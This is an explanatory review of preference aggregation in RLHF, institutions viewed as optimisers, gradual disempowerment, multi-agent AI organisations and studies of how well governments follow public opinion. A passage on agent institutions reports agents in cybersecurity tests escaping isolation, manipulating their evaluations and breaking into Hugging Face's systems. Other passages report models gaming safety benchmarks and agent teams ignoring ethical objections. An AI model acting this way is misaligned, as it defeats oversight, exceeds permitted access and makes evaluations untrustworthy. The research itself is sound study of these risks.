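The reward model gives each answer a score, *r*. It normally uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which predicts that people will choose *y* over *z* with probability $\sigma(r(y) - r(z))$. The function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ rises from 0 to 1, so a larger lead in the score means a more certain choice. Training looks for the scores that best fit the recorded choices. At the best fit, a small change in any one score no longer improves the result, and calculus turns this condition into

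$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big].$$

So the model's predicted average win rate for each answer equals the actual one. This predicted rate always rises with $r(y)$, so an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can score each answer independently.

The Borda method favours answers that do reasonably well against most others. This can help a compromise beat an answer that a narrow majority loves and everyone else hates. Critics complain that it also favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

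A worse problem is that near-copies can change the winner. Suppose 60 people prefer answer A to answer B, and 40 prefer B to A. A developer then adds B′, a slightly worse version of B that everyone ranks just below it. With two points for a first place and one for a second, the scores are:

| | From the 60 (A, B, B′) | From the 40 (B, B′, A) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 140 |
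| B′ | 0 | 40 | 40 |

B now wins, although 60 percent of people still prefer A. Nobody changed their mind about A and B, so the change in winner violates Arrow's independence condition. Language models easily produce many paraphrases of one answer, so the mix of answers in the training data can influence the result as much as people's opinions do.

According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers replace the votes on each pair of answers with the majority's choice before training. This changes the voting rule so that answers are ranked by how many others they beat, and A wins because it beats both B and B′. A step that looks like data cleaning can therefore determine which answer a chatbot learns to prefer.

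Halpern and colleagues also describe a proposal by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang to give an answer less weight when many others are similar to it. This keeps the rewards stable when someone adds a near-copy, but only if people are almost evenly split between nearly identical answers. In the example everyone prefers B to B′, so the guarantee does not apply. The developer also has to decide how to measure similarity, and two answers that differ by one word can give opposite advice.

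### When training overrides a unanimous preference

In the idealised case, where each answer can be scored independently, Borda scores always respect a unanimous preference. Real reward models cannot score answers independently, because the same internal numbers determine all the scores. Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that a simple reward model can then rank one answer above another that everyone prefers.

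Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain how this can happen with even one person. Suppose she cares a lot about accuracy and a little about politeness. Two of her three comparisons involve a big difference in politeness. In the third, she chooses an answer that is slightly more accurate and slightly less polite. If the model's total weight on the two qualities is capped, it does best by fitting the two big differences, so it puts nearly all the weight on politeness and gets the third comparison wrong. When several people disagree, their disagreements can limit the weights in a similar way without an explicit cap.

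Hollender and Kraiczy proved that somewhat more flexible reward models, including some small neural networks, can fail too. But they also found that the simplest models respect unanimity when the comparisons evenly cover every kind of difference between answers and those differences are equally large. Developers could try to get closer to these conditions by choosing more varied comparisons. Even then, the model may fail to reproduce a majority ranking that has no cycles.

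### How much welfare training can lose

Comparisons are also a weak measure of how much people care. Suppose 19 people out of 100 value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while the other 81 value A at 0 and B at 0.1. The average value is 0.19 for A and 0.081 for B. But if people choose less reliably when little is at stake, the 19 might pick A 99 percent of the time while the 81 pick B 61 percent of the time. Each answer would then win about half the comparisons, despite A's higher average value.

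Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this kind of loss. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio between the best average utility any model could give its users and the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 1 would be perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users might get only half the average utility that was possible. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, in which a number β measures how reliably people choose what they prefer.

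If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

even with unlimited participants. The proof uses a population much like the one above, but with many answers like B. All the comparisons look like ties, so no method can pick out A except by luck.

Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit exactly. It replaces the reward model with a game between two models, each scored on how often people prefer its answers to the other's, and looks for a strategy that no other strategy beats on average. Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, that strategy is a maximal lottery. In the example with a near-copy, it would choose A.

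Gölz and colleagues illustrate the guarantee with a case where people choose their worst option over their best 1 percent of the time. Then β is about 4.60 and the distortion of Nash learning is at most about 2.34, so users get at least 43 percent of the best possible average. For RLHF without the drift penalty, their upper bound is about 5.5, the square of 2.34. With the penalty, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β, and it has no upper limit if the developer pairs answers for comparison in certain ways.

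The exponential result depends on an unusual case with three possible answers. Nearly all the comparisons involve the third, which the starting model almost never gives. The drift penalty prevents the trained model from giving it much more often, so the model mostly gives one of the other two, which people have rarely compared with each other. It favors one that a tiny minority loves over one that nearly everyone likes a little.

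*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited: RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces the exponential loss to this mismatch between the compared answers and those the starting model gives. Haghtalab is an author of both papers. The reply studies a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards. Its distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible when there is no mismatch, and the loss stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. This is good evidence that disagreement among users does not by itself ruin RLHF. Developers can also reduce the mismatch by asking people to compare answers from the model they are about to train. But a minority can still suffer serious losses when the average result is good.

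Halpern and colleagues report that under some conditions, two comparisons from each person are enough to work out what kinds of preferences exist in a population and how common they are. With that information, developers could pursue goals other than a high average, such as protecting the people who do worst.

Another option is to give different people different answers. If half of users value only one answer and half value only another, any single policy achieves half of the possible welfare, but a chatbot that knows which group each user belongs to can satisfy them all. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the best possible guarantee to many overlapping groups at once. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, its method had an average distortion of 1.08 for the worst-off group, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.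 Giving different answers works for coffee and for many questions people ask a chatbot, but a town can't use the same money to build the bridge for some residents and the clinic for others.

### Getting honest feedback

People who compare answers for an AI company may want to influence the model. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that with one existing method, a single dishonest participant can ruin the result for everyone. The participant exaggerates a preference about a feature of the answers that nobody really cares about, which gives them far more influence over the other features.

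A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by lying about their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, a strategyproof method with *k* participants can guarantee at most 1/*k* of the best possible welfare. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which such a method must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed answers. Either can be terrible for almost everyone.

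One proposed compromise takes the median of what people want for each feature. Someone above the median cannot raise it by exaggerating, just as an extreme voter cannot move the median in Black's theorem. The method is only approximately strategyproof, but the gain from lying shrinks as each person makes more comparisons. The model approaches the best possible one as the numbers of people and comparisons both increase. These results require that the model can adjust each feature independently, for instance becoming more cautious without becoming less detailed.

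Wojtowicz and colleagues instead make honesty each participant's best strategy by ignoring strength of preference. Their system settles each question by a vote on which answer people prefer, or by following a randomly chosen person. Nobody can gain by exaggerating because the system counts only which answer each person prefers. They also show that ordinary RLHF behaves, on average, as if it picked a random participant for each question, if the model faces the same mix of questions in training and in use. It is also strategyproof if participants always choose the answer they prefer. The method that Kleine Buening and colleagues manipulated is vulnerable because it estimates how strongly each person feels.

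Ignoring the strength of people's preferences can in theory cause unlimited losses, since a majority with a slight preference can override a few people with a great deal at stake. Wojtowicz and colleagues found only limited losses in four sets of real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and dilemmas over whom a vehicle should save. For kidneys and food, people mostly disagreed about how much things mattered rather than which option was better.

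RLHF, following randomly chosen participants and maximising total welfare each left some of the 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers worse off than if answers had been picked at random. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore tested a system that maximises total welfare but lets nobody fall below a set minimum. It protected those people, but average welfare fell further as the minimum rose. Most of that loss came from a few people whose preferences were hard to reconcile with everyone else's.

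## Large institutions compared with powerful AI

The theorems about combining preferences apply equally to parliaments and chatbots. Konya and colleagues extend the parallel to how institutions and AI systems choose their actions. They treat both as optimisers, meaning that both reliably push the world toward some outcomes over others.

### One equation for both

A powerful institution is an organisation, such as a government or firm, whose decisions have a large effect on the future. Konya and colleagues argue that most such institutions already work much like an alignment system. They identify possible actions, predict the effects and pick the best, but "best" is relative to some goal $G_t$, which may have little to do with what people want:

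$$a^* = \underset{a \in \Gamma(x_t)}{\operatorname{argmax}} \sum_{\tau=t+1}^{\infty} \sum_{k} P(x_\tau^k \mid x_t, a)\, \phi(x_\tau^k, G_t)$$

This is the equation for an alignment system with $G_t$ in place of $w_t$, the will of humanity, so $\phi$ now measures how well a future state fits the institution's goal. Suppose a company owns the site where the town could build a coal plant or a solar plant, and would earn more from coal. If the company's goal is profit, it builds the coal plant, even though averaging the residents' wishes favoured solar. Aligning the company means replacing $G_t$ with the will of its stakeholders, by which Konya and colleagues mean everyone its decisions affect.

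Each part of an institution usually gets its goals from another part. A board sets a profit target, the sales department turns it into a quota, and a call centre turns the quota into a number of calls per hour. Konya and colleagues therefore describe an institution as a network of decision-making systems, some of which set goals for others. If a reformer changes the goal at the top, the call centre may still measure its work in calls per hour.

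Konya and colleagues suggest starting with decisions that are already supposed to serve the public, such as votes in a legislature, and giving the decision-makers a better record of what the public wants. Elsewhere, reformers would have to "hijack" an existing process and change its goal. That would require support from powerful insiders, who would lose power to the stakeholders. They expect this political obstacle to be harder to overcome than the technical ones.

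Firms have to sell things that people want, but this may not reduce their need for reform much, because purchases mostly reveal which products people want to own or use. Purchases reveal little about the wishes of someone who lives beside a firm's factory and buys nothing from it.

Konya and colleagues also imagine an institution without these obstacles, a government for a new colony on Mars. Citizens would make the laws directly, using deliberative tools. An executive would handle emergencies and matters that need special expertise, guided by a continuously updated record of public wishes. Citizens could dismiss its members. Officials would hold deliberative polls to find out whether the public knew enough to decide an issue. A large change in opinion after the discussion would suggest that people had been poorly informed, and the executive or a citizens' assembly might then decide the issue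 instead. This test would give considerable power to whoever runs the discussion, since a persuasive but one-sided briefing could also change people's minds.

### A comparison older than computers

Hobbes opened *Leviathan* by calling the state an "artificial man", with the sovereign as its soul and officials as its joints. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, argued in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) that an organisation is a kind of machine when it uses people as cogs and levers.

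Two science fiction writers applied the idea to AI in December 2017. Charles Stross told a hackers' congress in Germany that corporations were slow AIs. Ted Chiang argued in BuzzFeed News that technology executives who feared a machine pursuing one goal whatever the consequences were describing their own companies. The political theorist David Runciman developed the comparison in his book *The Handover* (2023), which treats states and corporations as artificial agents that people gave much of their power to long before computers existed.

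People have drawn opposite lessons from this history. Some think that if we cannot control oil companies, we have no hope of controlling superintelligence. Others point out that corporations have made many people richer without destroying humanity, and expect the same of AI. Both conclusions depend on institutions and AI being similarly capable and failing in similar ways, which is a much stronger claim than saying that both are optimisers.

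### Where the comparison breaks down

Real institutions rarely pursue one goal consistently. A hospital's doctors, accountants and governors want different things, and its policy may depend on who attended the last meeting. The equation describes such an organisation only roughly, just as economists describe people only roughly when they assume that everyone maximises income.

Institutions also have limited intelligence. Specialists can work together to design an airliner that none of them could design alone, but other problems are hard to divide. If the quality of people's ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, the best idea from ten people will average about 115, from a hundred people about 125, and from a thousand only about 132. Even this assumes that people think independently and that their managers can recognise the best idea. Yudkowsky has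 argued on Arbital that corporations lack most of the abilities that would make a superintelligence dangerous. A superintelligence might find plans that no person would think of or recognise as good.

Large organisations are safer than an equally ambitious AI would be because they depend on people. They can do a great deal of work at once, but they react slowly because decisions pass through people, which gives courts, journalists and competitors time to respond. Their employees can also refuse orders, leak documents or go on strike. A company that opens a hundred branches has to hire and train people for each one, whereas anyone with enough computing power can copy an AI system.

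In other ways institutions are harder to correct. A developer can retrain a model, restore an earlier version or test thousands of copies, but nobody can copy a finance ministry to test which rules prevent corruption. Törnberg (2026) points out in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that human institutions differ in their members, resources and histories as well as their rules, so it is hard to tell what any one rule does. Institutions can also hire lawyers and lobbyists to oppose reform.

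The advantage of being able to test AI depends on whether models behave the same way in tests as in use. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites experiments in which models trained on descriptions of safety evaluations refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. Their scores may therefore exaggerate how safe they are elsewhere.

The comparison is most useful for deciding which controls could transfer from institutions to AI. Separating powers and keeping records that outsiders can inspect might work for both. Annual audits may be too slow for AI, and if a government replaces its police with obedient machines, there are no longer officers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

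### Gradual disempowerment

Many of the things that keep institutions safe depend on their needing people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose control of its future simply because institutions stopped needing people, without any AI system plotting to take over. Deger Turan co-authored both this paper and *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*. The argument has six steps:

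1. Economies, cultures and states shape the future, and they broadly give people what they want. Nothing guarantees that they will continue to do so.
2. People keep them aligned deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because these systems need human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, people will have less influence of both kinds.
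4. Where these systems already reward things that harm people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. Problems in one system spread to the others, as when companies use their wealth to influence laws.
6. People could end up unable to influence what happens or command resources, and eventually perhaps unable to feed themselves.

Companies and states depend on people. Wages have made up around 60 percent of the US economy for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent. Shops sell what people want because people have money, which most of them earn by working. States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Even a dictator has to worry that soldiers might refuse an order or join a coup. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence gave governments a reason to educate their citizens and grant them political rights.

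A rentier state is a country that lives largely on income such as oil revenue. Its government needs little tax from its citizens, so it has less reason to listen to them, and it can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might behave the same way. It could also use AI for surveillance and policing, which would make protest less effective. If AI systems also drafted and interpreted the laws, citizens might need another AI system to tell them what their rights were.

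Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that destroyed its followers eventually ran out of people to spread it. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology no matter how many people it harmed.

In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people might be richer than ever but direct a shrinking share of economic activity, much like the contented residents of the Provider's town. In the more extreme one, AI-run businesses could outbid people for land and energy until even necessities became unaffordable.

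One objection is that new technology has usually made people better off. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to do more complex ones, but AI may take over those too. Another objection is that people would notice the process and stop it. But a company that kept its human managers might lose business to one that did not, and a country that limited AI might fall behind its rivals, so effective limits would need wide international agreement.

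Governments could tax AI and share out the proceeds. That would protect people's incomes but leave them dependent on a state that no longer needed them. People might instead live on their shares in AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's reply to this idea, which is that England's landowners began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

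Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object more generally that AI is a "normal technology", whose effects depend on the people and institutions that adopt it. Großmann accepts this but replies that institutions also adapt to new capabilities and incentives, which can create new risks.

The third step is less secure than the second. Retired people in democracies do little paid work and do not serve in the army, yet governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. So political rights can survive for decades after a state has less economic need for some of its citizens or for their taxes. But Norway still needs its workers, police and soldiers, and most pensioners have children who work. No country has yet stopped needing nearly all of its people at once. The argument gives a good reason to expect that institutions would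 have weaker incentives to serve people, but it doesn't show that all of them would stop doing so.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes, taxing AI revenue, speeding up democratic processes and giving people AI delegates to represent their interests. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. They also doubt that direct democracy would be enough, since a state that follows public opinion more closely is more vulnerable to whatever shapes that opinion. That vulnerability is a problem for any plan to replace an institution's goal with its stakeholders' will. If their argument is right, reformers have a reason to act soon, while citizens can still withhold the work and taxes that governments need.

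### Full-stack alignment

Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that solving direct alignment, so that every AI system does exactly what its operator intends, could still lead to bad outcomes, because obedient AI would make institutions with bad goals more effective. A trading program could comply with financial regulations while exploiting every gap in them, and an automated company could pursue profit more ruthlessly than human managers would. They therefore want to align the whole "stack", from the AI systems people use to companies, markets and governments, with what people value.

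They use social media to show how values get lost between these levels. Suppose a woman joins a social network because she wants closer friendships. The recommendation algorithm has data only on what she clicks and how long she stays, so it promotes whatever keeps her scrolling. The company's managers look at the number of daily users, and its investors look at quarterly revenue. Everyone may meet their targets even if she has made no friends. In the equation's terms, each level has its own $G_t$, and each is a poor substitute for what she wanted.

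Edelman and colleagues identify two other causes of misalignment. The first is that people never express some of the goals they share. Once politicians judge schools by test scores, for example, voters argue about how to raise the scores and may never ask whether schools should produce creative adults. The second is that institutions are slow to correct, because laws take years to change while technology changes much faster.

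They blame part of the problem on how designers represent values. A list of preferences shows that someone chose one thing over another but not why, so it can't distinguish friendship from addiction. It also makes a dispute about free speech look like a difference in taste, when each side has reasons that the other might answer. Written principles can be too vague. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an instruction to "be helpful" doesn't settle whether an AI should provide them or help the student learn. People asked about their values may also answer with political slogans, which show their political allegiance more than what they care about.

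Both criticisms apply to the will matrix, which records preferences about short pieces of text and has no place for the reasons behind them.

Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which specify what can count as a value or a social norm and how values relate. They compare such a model to a grammar, which limits how people form sentences but not what they can say. A model might count only things people regard as part of living well, or only norms that a community really practises. It might require that a value be beneficial from many points of view, or that a new value correct an error in an old one. If a user asked about healthy living, an assistant using such a model would not assume that she wanted to live as long as possible. It might find out that she cared more about having the energy to enjoy physical activity.

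The main difficulty is deciding who sets the rules for what counts as a value. If values must be part of living well, the wish to be rich may not count, because money is only a means to other things. Konya and colleagues deliberately avoided this kind of restriction. Thick models could help people explain what they want, but they would also give their designers power over which wishes counted.

Better information wouldn't necessarily change a company's incentives either. Managers might know that the woman wants friends and still make more money by keeping her scrolling. Edelman and colleagues propose AI "market intermediaries" that would negotiate for large groups of consumers and pay companies according to how much they improved customers' lives by the customers' own standards. This would reward a company for helping her make friends, but only if someone could measure the improvement in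 a way the company couldn't manipulate. Edelman and colleagues leave that problem open and describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical".

### Organisations made of AI agents

Researchers can now build small organisations out of AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as sending messages and editing files. This lets them test whether an organisation made of well-behaved agents also behaves well.

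*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) compares single agents with teams running the same model on the same twelve tasks. In ten of them, the agents acted as consultants for a business. The researchers based these tasks on conduct that US federal agencies had taken action against. One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, a goal that a real lender had pursued through discriminatory lending. In the other two tasks, the agents wrote software, in one case to recommend news and in the other to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection.

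A language model graded the consulting proposals for business value and for ethics, using criteria from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams scored higher on business value, but the single agents scored 2.92 points higher on the seven-point ethics scale. This was partly because single agents refused more tasks, and a refusal received a perfect ethics score. Without the refusals, the difference was still 2.27 points. Human raters who judged 74 of the proposals also preferred the single agents' ethics, giving them an average of 0.72 out of 1 and the teams 0.38.

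The transcripts suggest why. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but those assigned narrow tasks, such as financial projections, mostly just completed them. When an agent objected or refused to take part, its colleagues ignored its emails and stopped writing to it. The final proposal then came from the agents who had no objections.

The effect varied greatly between models. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap in the consulting tasks fell from 0.483 to 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap also nearly disappeared in the sepsis task but did not shrink in the news task. Shen and colleagues found little or no gap in most tests of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, although GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone.

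Several of the same researchers looked for causes and remedies in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026). They used two software tasks like the earlier ones, with goals that no program could meet together. In the sepsis task, the agents had to choose between saving lives and limiting costs. Their program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445.

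Each team had a manager and eight programmers. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams' programs than for single agents' programs. But in the news task, the same model had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So a developer can't assume that a more capable model will behave better in a team, or that a team that does well on one task will do well on another.

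Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. Psychologists have studied this in bystanders to emergencies since the 1960s. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, to notice that it harmed patients, or to fix it once they noticed. Across the five models, single agents caught about 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams. The difference fell to about 4 points after the researchers controlled for these three behaviours. This explanation worked less well in the news task.

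Group chats and peer review did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and free to change any file. In the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to the level of single agents. In the news task, it worked for most models, though teams running Claude Opus 4.6 remained 8 points behind. Many human organisations do the same when they appoint a safety officer with the authority to stop work.

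Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models and treated the single agent's choice between cost and safety as the right one, though the public might choose differently. Großmann notes that no study of this kind has shown that its single agents were perfectly aligned. Still, the experiments show that good behaviour can disappear when a model joins a team. Großmann concludes that people have to establish alignment again at each level of organisation. If so, a government could serve the public badly even if it staffed every department with AI systems that served the public well on their own.

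### Designing institutions for agents

Agents can also form organisations that nobody planned. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests were supposed to work in isolation but found a way to communicate. Törnberg recounts that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up the work and organised efforts to manipulate their own evaluations. About 700 took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn more about the evaluation. Großmann quotes one agent that recognised the break-in was outside the intended scope but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were "doing it".

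Törnberg argues that AI researchers should study and design the institutions in which agents work as well as the agents. Copying human institutions would not be enough. A scientist who fakes data may lose her reputation, but an agent with a bad reputation can come back under another name, so Törnberg would hold the person or organisation running the agent responsible. Agreement among agents can also be misleading, because a hundred copies of one model may all make the same mistake.

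He proposes seven principles and illustrates them with scientific journals for AI agents that do research. Anyone who wanted their agents to publish would have to contribute reviews. Authors could appeal against editors' decisions, and reviewers would judge separately whether a result was sound and whether it was important. Reviewers would use different models where possible and record their opinions before seeing anyone else's. Journals would reward corrections as well as new results. People would decide what the research was for and revise the rules as they learned how agents responded to them.

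Researchers could test such rules in a way that is impossible with human institutions. They could give the same tasks to two matched populations of agents, require reviewing in one and make it voluntary in the other, and compare the results. Törnberg runs an experimental journal called MoltJournal that applies several of his principles, but he reports no results from it. He also notes that experiments could show whether agents follow the goals people set, but not whether those goals are legitimate. A rule that worked for agents would also not necessarily work in a ministry, where officials have careers to protect and remember past conflicts.

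## How far governments and firms follow the public

Replacing an institution's goal with the public's will would gain little if the institution already did what people want. Konya and colleagues tried to quantify how far today's institutions do this. They estimate that about 5 of the roughly 20 terawatts of power humanity uses serve its will.

### The estimate in terawatts

Konya and colleagues use "will power" for energy use that accords with people's will. It cannot exceed the full 20 terawatts. Their low figure is 1 terawatt, roughly what all human bodies consume, which would be right if people controlled their own movements and nothing else. To find a value in between, they sort countries by type of government and assign each type a share. They also guess what the shares would be if their programme succeeded:

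| Type of government | Share serving people's will now | Share if the programme succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | 60% | 85% |
| Electoral democracy | 30% | 65% |
| Electoral autocracy | 15% | 35% |
| Closed autocracy | 10% | 25% |
| No data | 23% | 53% |

The estimates assume that a country's energy use is proportional to its population, and that half the energy people's bodies use goes towards things that fit humanity's will. They come to 4.6 terawatts now, rounded up to 5, and 8.7 terawatts after the reforms, rounded up to 9.

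The proposed spending is based on firms' one-to-fifty ratio of market research to execution. For a gain of 5 terawatts, slightly more than the proposal forecasts, one-fiftieth is 0.1 terawatts, or roughly 800 billion kilowatt-hours a year. At 10 cents each, that is $80 billion, which the proposal rounds up to $100 billion. A gain of only half a terawatt would justify about $10 billion.

Nobody measured any of the shares in the table. The 23 percent used for countries without data is meant to be the average of the four types, which is actually about 29 percent, but this error hardly matters because few people live in those countries. Ignoring differences in energy use matters more. People in most developed countries use over 200 gigajoules a year, compared with a world average of about 76. Many of these countries are liberal democracies, so real consumption figures would probably raise the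 estimate. The main weakness is that the calculation assumes liberal democracies serve their citizens' will six times as well as closed autocracies, so it cannot be evidence that they do. The spending figure also assumes that what firms usually spend on research is the right amount, and that spending it would produce the gain.

Energy is a weak measure of will even with perfect data. If better insulation kept every home just as warm with 1 terawatt less, will power would fall from 5 terawatts to 4, and its share of all energy use from 25 percent to about 21, although nobody would be worse off. The same energy can also serve one person's will and frustrate another's, as when a lorry delivers a baker's bread at four in the morning and wakes the neighbours. Counting the lorry's fuel as aligned or unaligned would require a rule for aggregating their conflicting wishes.

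### American policy and American opinion

Political scientists measure this more directly by comparing what governments did with what people told pollsters they wanted. The best-known study is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 questions about proposed policy changes from national surveys between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether each change took place within four years. They estimated support for each change among Americans at the middle and at the 90th percentile of the income distribution, and recorded which interest groups were for and against it.

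The figures below show how strongly support for a change went with its adoption. Zero means no link.

| Whose support | Considered alone | Considered together |
|---|---|---|
| Middle-income people | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| High-income people | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Support among middle-income Americans appears important when considered alone, but almost none of its effect remains after accounting for the preferences of affluent Americans and the positions of interest groups. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence" on policy, and several newspapers reported that the United States was an oligarchy.

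Gilens and Page's conclusion depends on separating the influence of middle-income people from that of affluent people, though the two groups usually agree. The correlation between their preferences was 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match, and it was still 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for errors that affected both groups' answers. Bashir (2015) argued that their method could not reliably separate the influence of groups with such similar preferences. In simulated data where middle-income people had considerable influence, the method's estimate of that influence was close to zero in more than 20 percent of trials.

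Gilens rejected Bashir's simulation, with good reason. Bashir generated about 50,000 datasets and kept only the 2,500 that resembled the real data in certain ways. Those datasets had an unusually weak link between middle-income opinion and policy, and converting the simulated outcomes to yes or no weakened it further. Without these two steps, under 1 percent of trials produced an estimate of practically no influence.

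Bashir's other main criticism, which needs no simulation, is that middle-income people got their way in 47 percent of the 185 cases where the two income groups were on opposite sides. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the rich win*, reconsidered the same research and found that the rich and the middle agreed more than 90 percent of the time, and that the rich won only 53 percent of the disagreements.

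But a group can get its way without influencing anyone. Only 588 of the 1,779 proposed changes took place, so a group that opposed every one of them would have "won" two-thirds of the time. When the two groups disagreed, middle-income people were more likely to prefer things as they were, so the difficulty of passing laws may explain much of their 47 percent win rate. Win rates also depend on how a disagreement is defined, according to a 2020 study by Bowman that compared many versions of the analysis. In that study, the preferences of the wealthy affected a proposal's chances in a way that those of the middle class and the poor did not.

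Even so, the wealthy do not seem to control most outcomes. Gilens and Page's model explains only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes, and 23 percent of changes went through when neither income group favoured them. The questions also overlap. At least nine were about the North American Free Trade Agreement, and each counted as a separate victory for the wealthy.

The political scientist Peter Enns has criticised a different step, the common practice of looking only at proposals on which the income groups differ by some minimum amount. Researchers do this because those proposals seem to show whom the government listens to. In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, Enns found that even on these proposals, policy ended up about where it would have been if officials had represented the middle class and ignored the affluent. The proposals most popular with one group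 were usually the most popular with the other, even if the two groups supported them to different degrees.

Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that restricting the data in this way produced Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data vanishes or reverses when someone combines the parts. An invented example with equal numbers of four kinds of proposal shows how this can happen:

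| | Middle-income support | High-income support | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| More popular with the rich | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| More popular with the rich | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| More popular with the middle | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| More popular with the middle | 70% | 50% | 30% |

In both the top and bottom halves of the table, proposals with more middle-income support pass more often. But across the whole table, 30 percent of proposals pass whether middle-income support is 30, 50 or 70 percent, so policy seems unrelated to what middle-income people want.

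But the example does not show that the middle has influence. Officials who listened only to the rich would produce the same figures. So would officials who listened only to the middle, if the proposals in the top half passed more easily for some other reason, such as costing less. Enns's argument is a strong reason to doubt that American policy is unrelated to ordinary people's wishes, but a weaker reason to think those wishes cause it.

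Long-run averages can also hide the effect of elections. In *Which groups win policy under each party?*, Grossmann interviewed Agustin Markarian about a study with Jacob Hacker, Mackenzie Lockhart and Zoltan Hajnal. The study, which looked at race as well as income, found that different groups' opinions prevailed under Democratic and Republican administrations, so a group could do about as well as any other over twenty years and still be on the losing side for half of that time.

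### The same comparison in Europe

The United States has unusually high income inequality and expensive election campaigns, so other democracies might treat rich and poor more equally. *The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (Persson and Sundell, 2023) tested this with about 3,000 policy proposals in thirty European countries between 1978 and 2017. It used survey answers from about two million people, and research assistants checked whether each proposal became policy within five years.

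Congruence is the share of a group whose preference matched what the government did. If 60 percent of low-income people wanted a tax cut, their congruence was 60 percent if the government made the cut and 40 percent if it didn't. On average across Europe, congruence was 53.7 percent for the poorest fifth, 55.1 percent for the middle three-fifths and 57.1 percent for the richest fifth. The gap is small, but the rich did better than the poor in 92 percent of the years. Countries differed more than income groups did. Congruence for the poor in Denmark and Portugal was about 58 percent, higher than the European average for the rich.

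Part of the gap may come from inertia. On average, 51.3 percent of low-income people and 48.0 percent of high-income people supported a proposed change. If governments had changed nothing, policy would have matched the views of 48.7 percent of the poor and 52.0 percent of the rich on average, a gap almost as large as the real one. Governments did adopt some of the proposals, so inertia cannot explain everything. Inertia helped the rich in Europe but seems to have helped middle-income people in the American data.

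The ranking also depends on the measure. If we count a group as getting its way whenever most of its members agree with the outcome, the poor got their way 40 percent of the time, the rich 48 percent and the middle 51 percent. The poor came last on both measures, so it is safer to conclude that they came last than that the rich came first.

A study of four countries found a larger difference. *Unequal Responsiveness and Government Partisanship in Northwest Europe* (2023) reports that policy matched the preferences of affluent citizens much better than those of low- and middle-income citizens in Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden. The *Unequal Democracies online appendix* (2023) gives figures for how much a proposal's chance of adoption within four years rose with each group's support:

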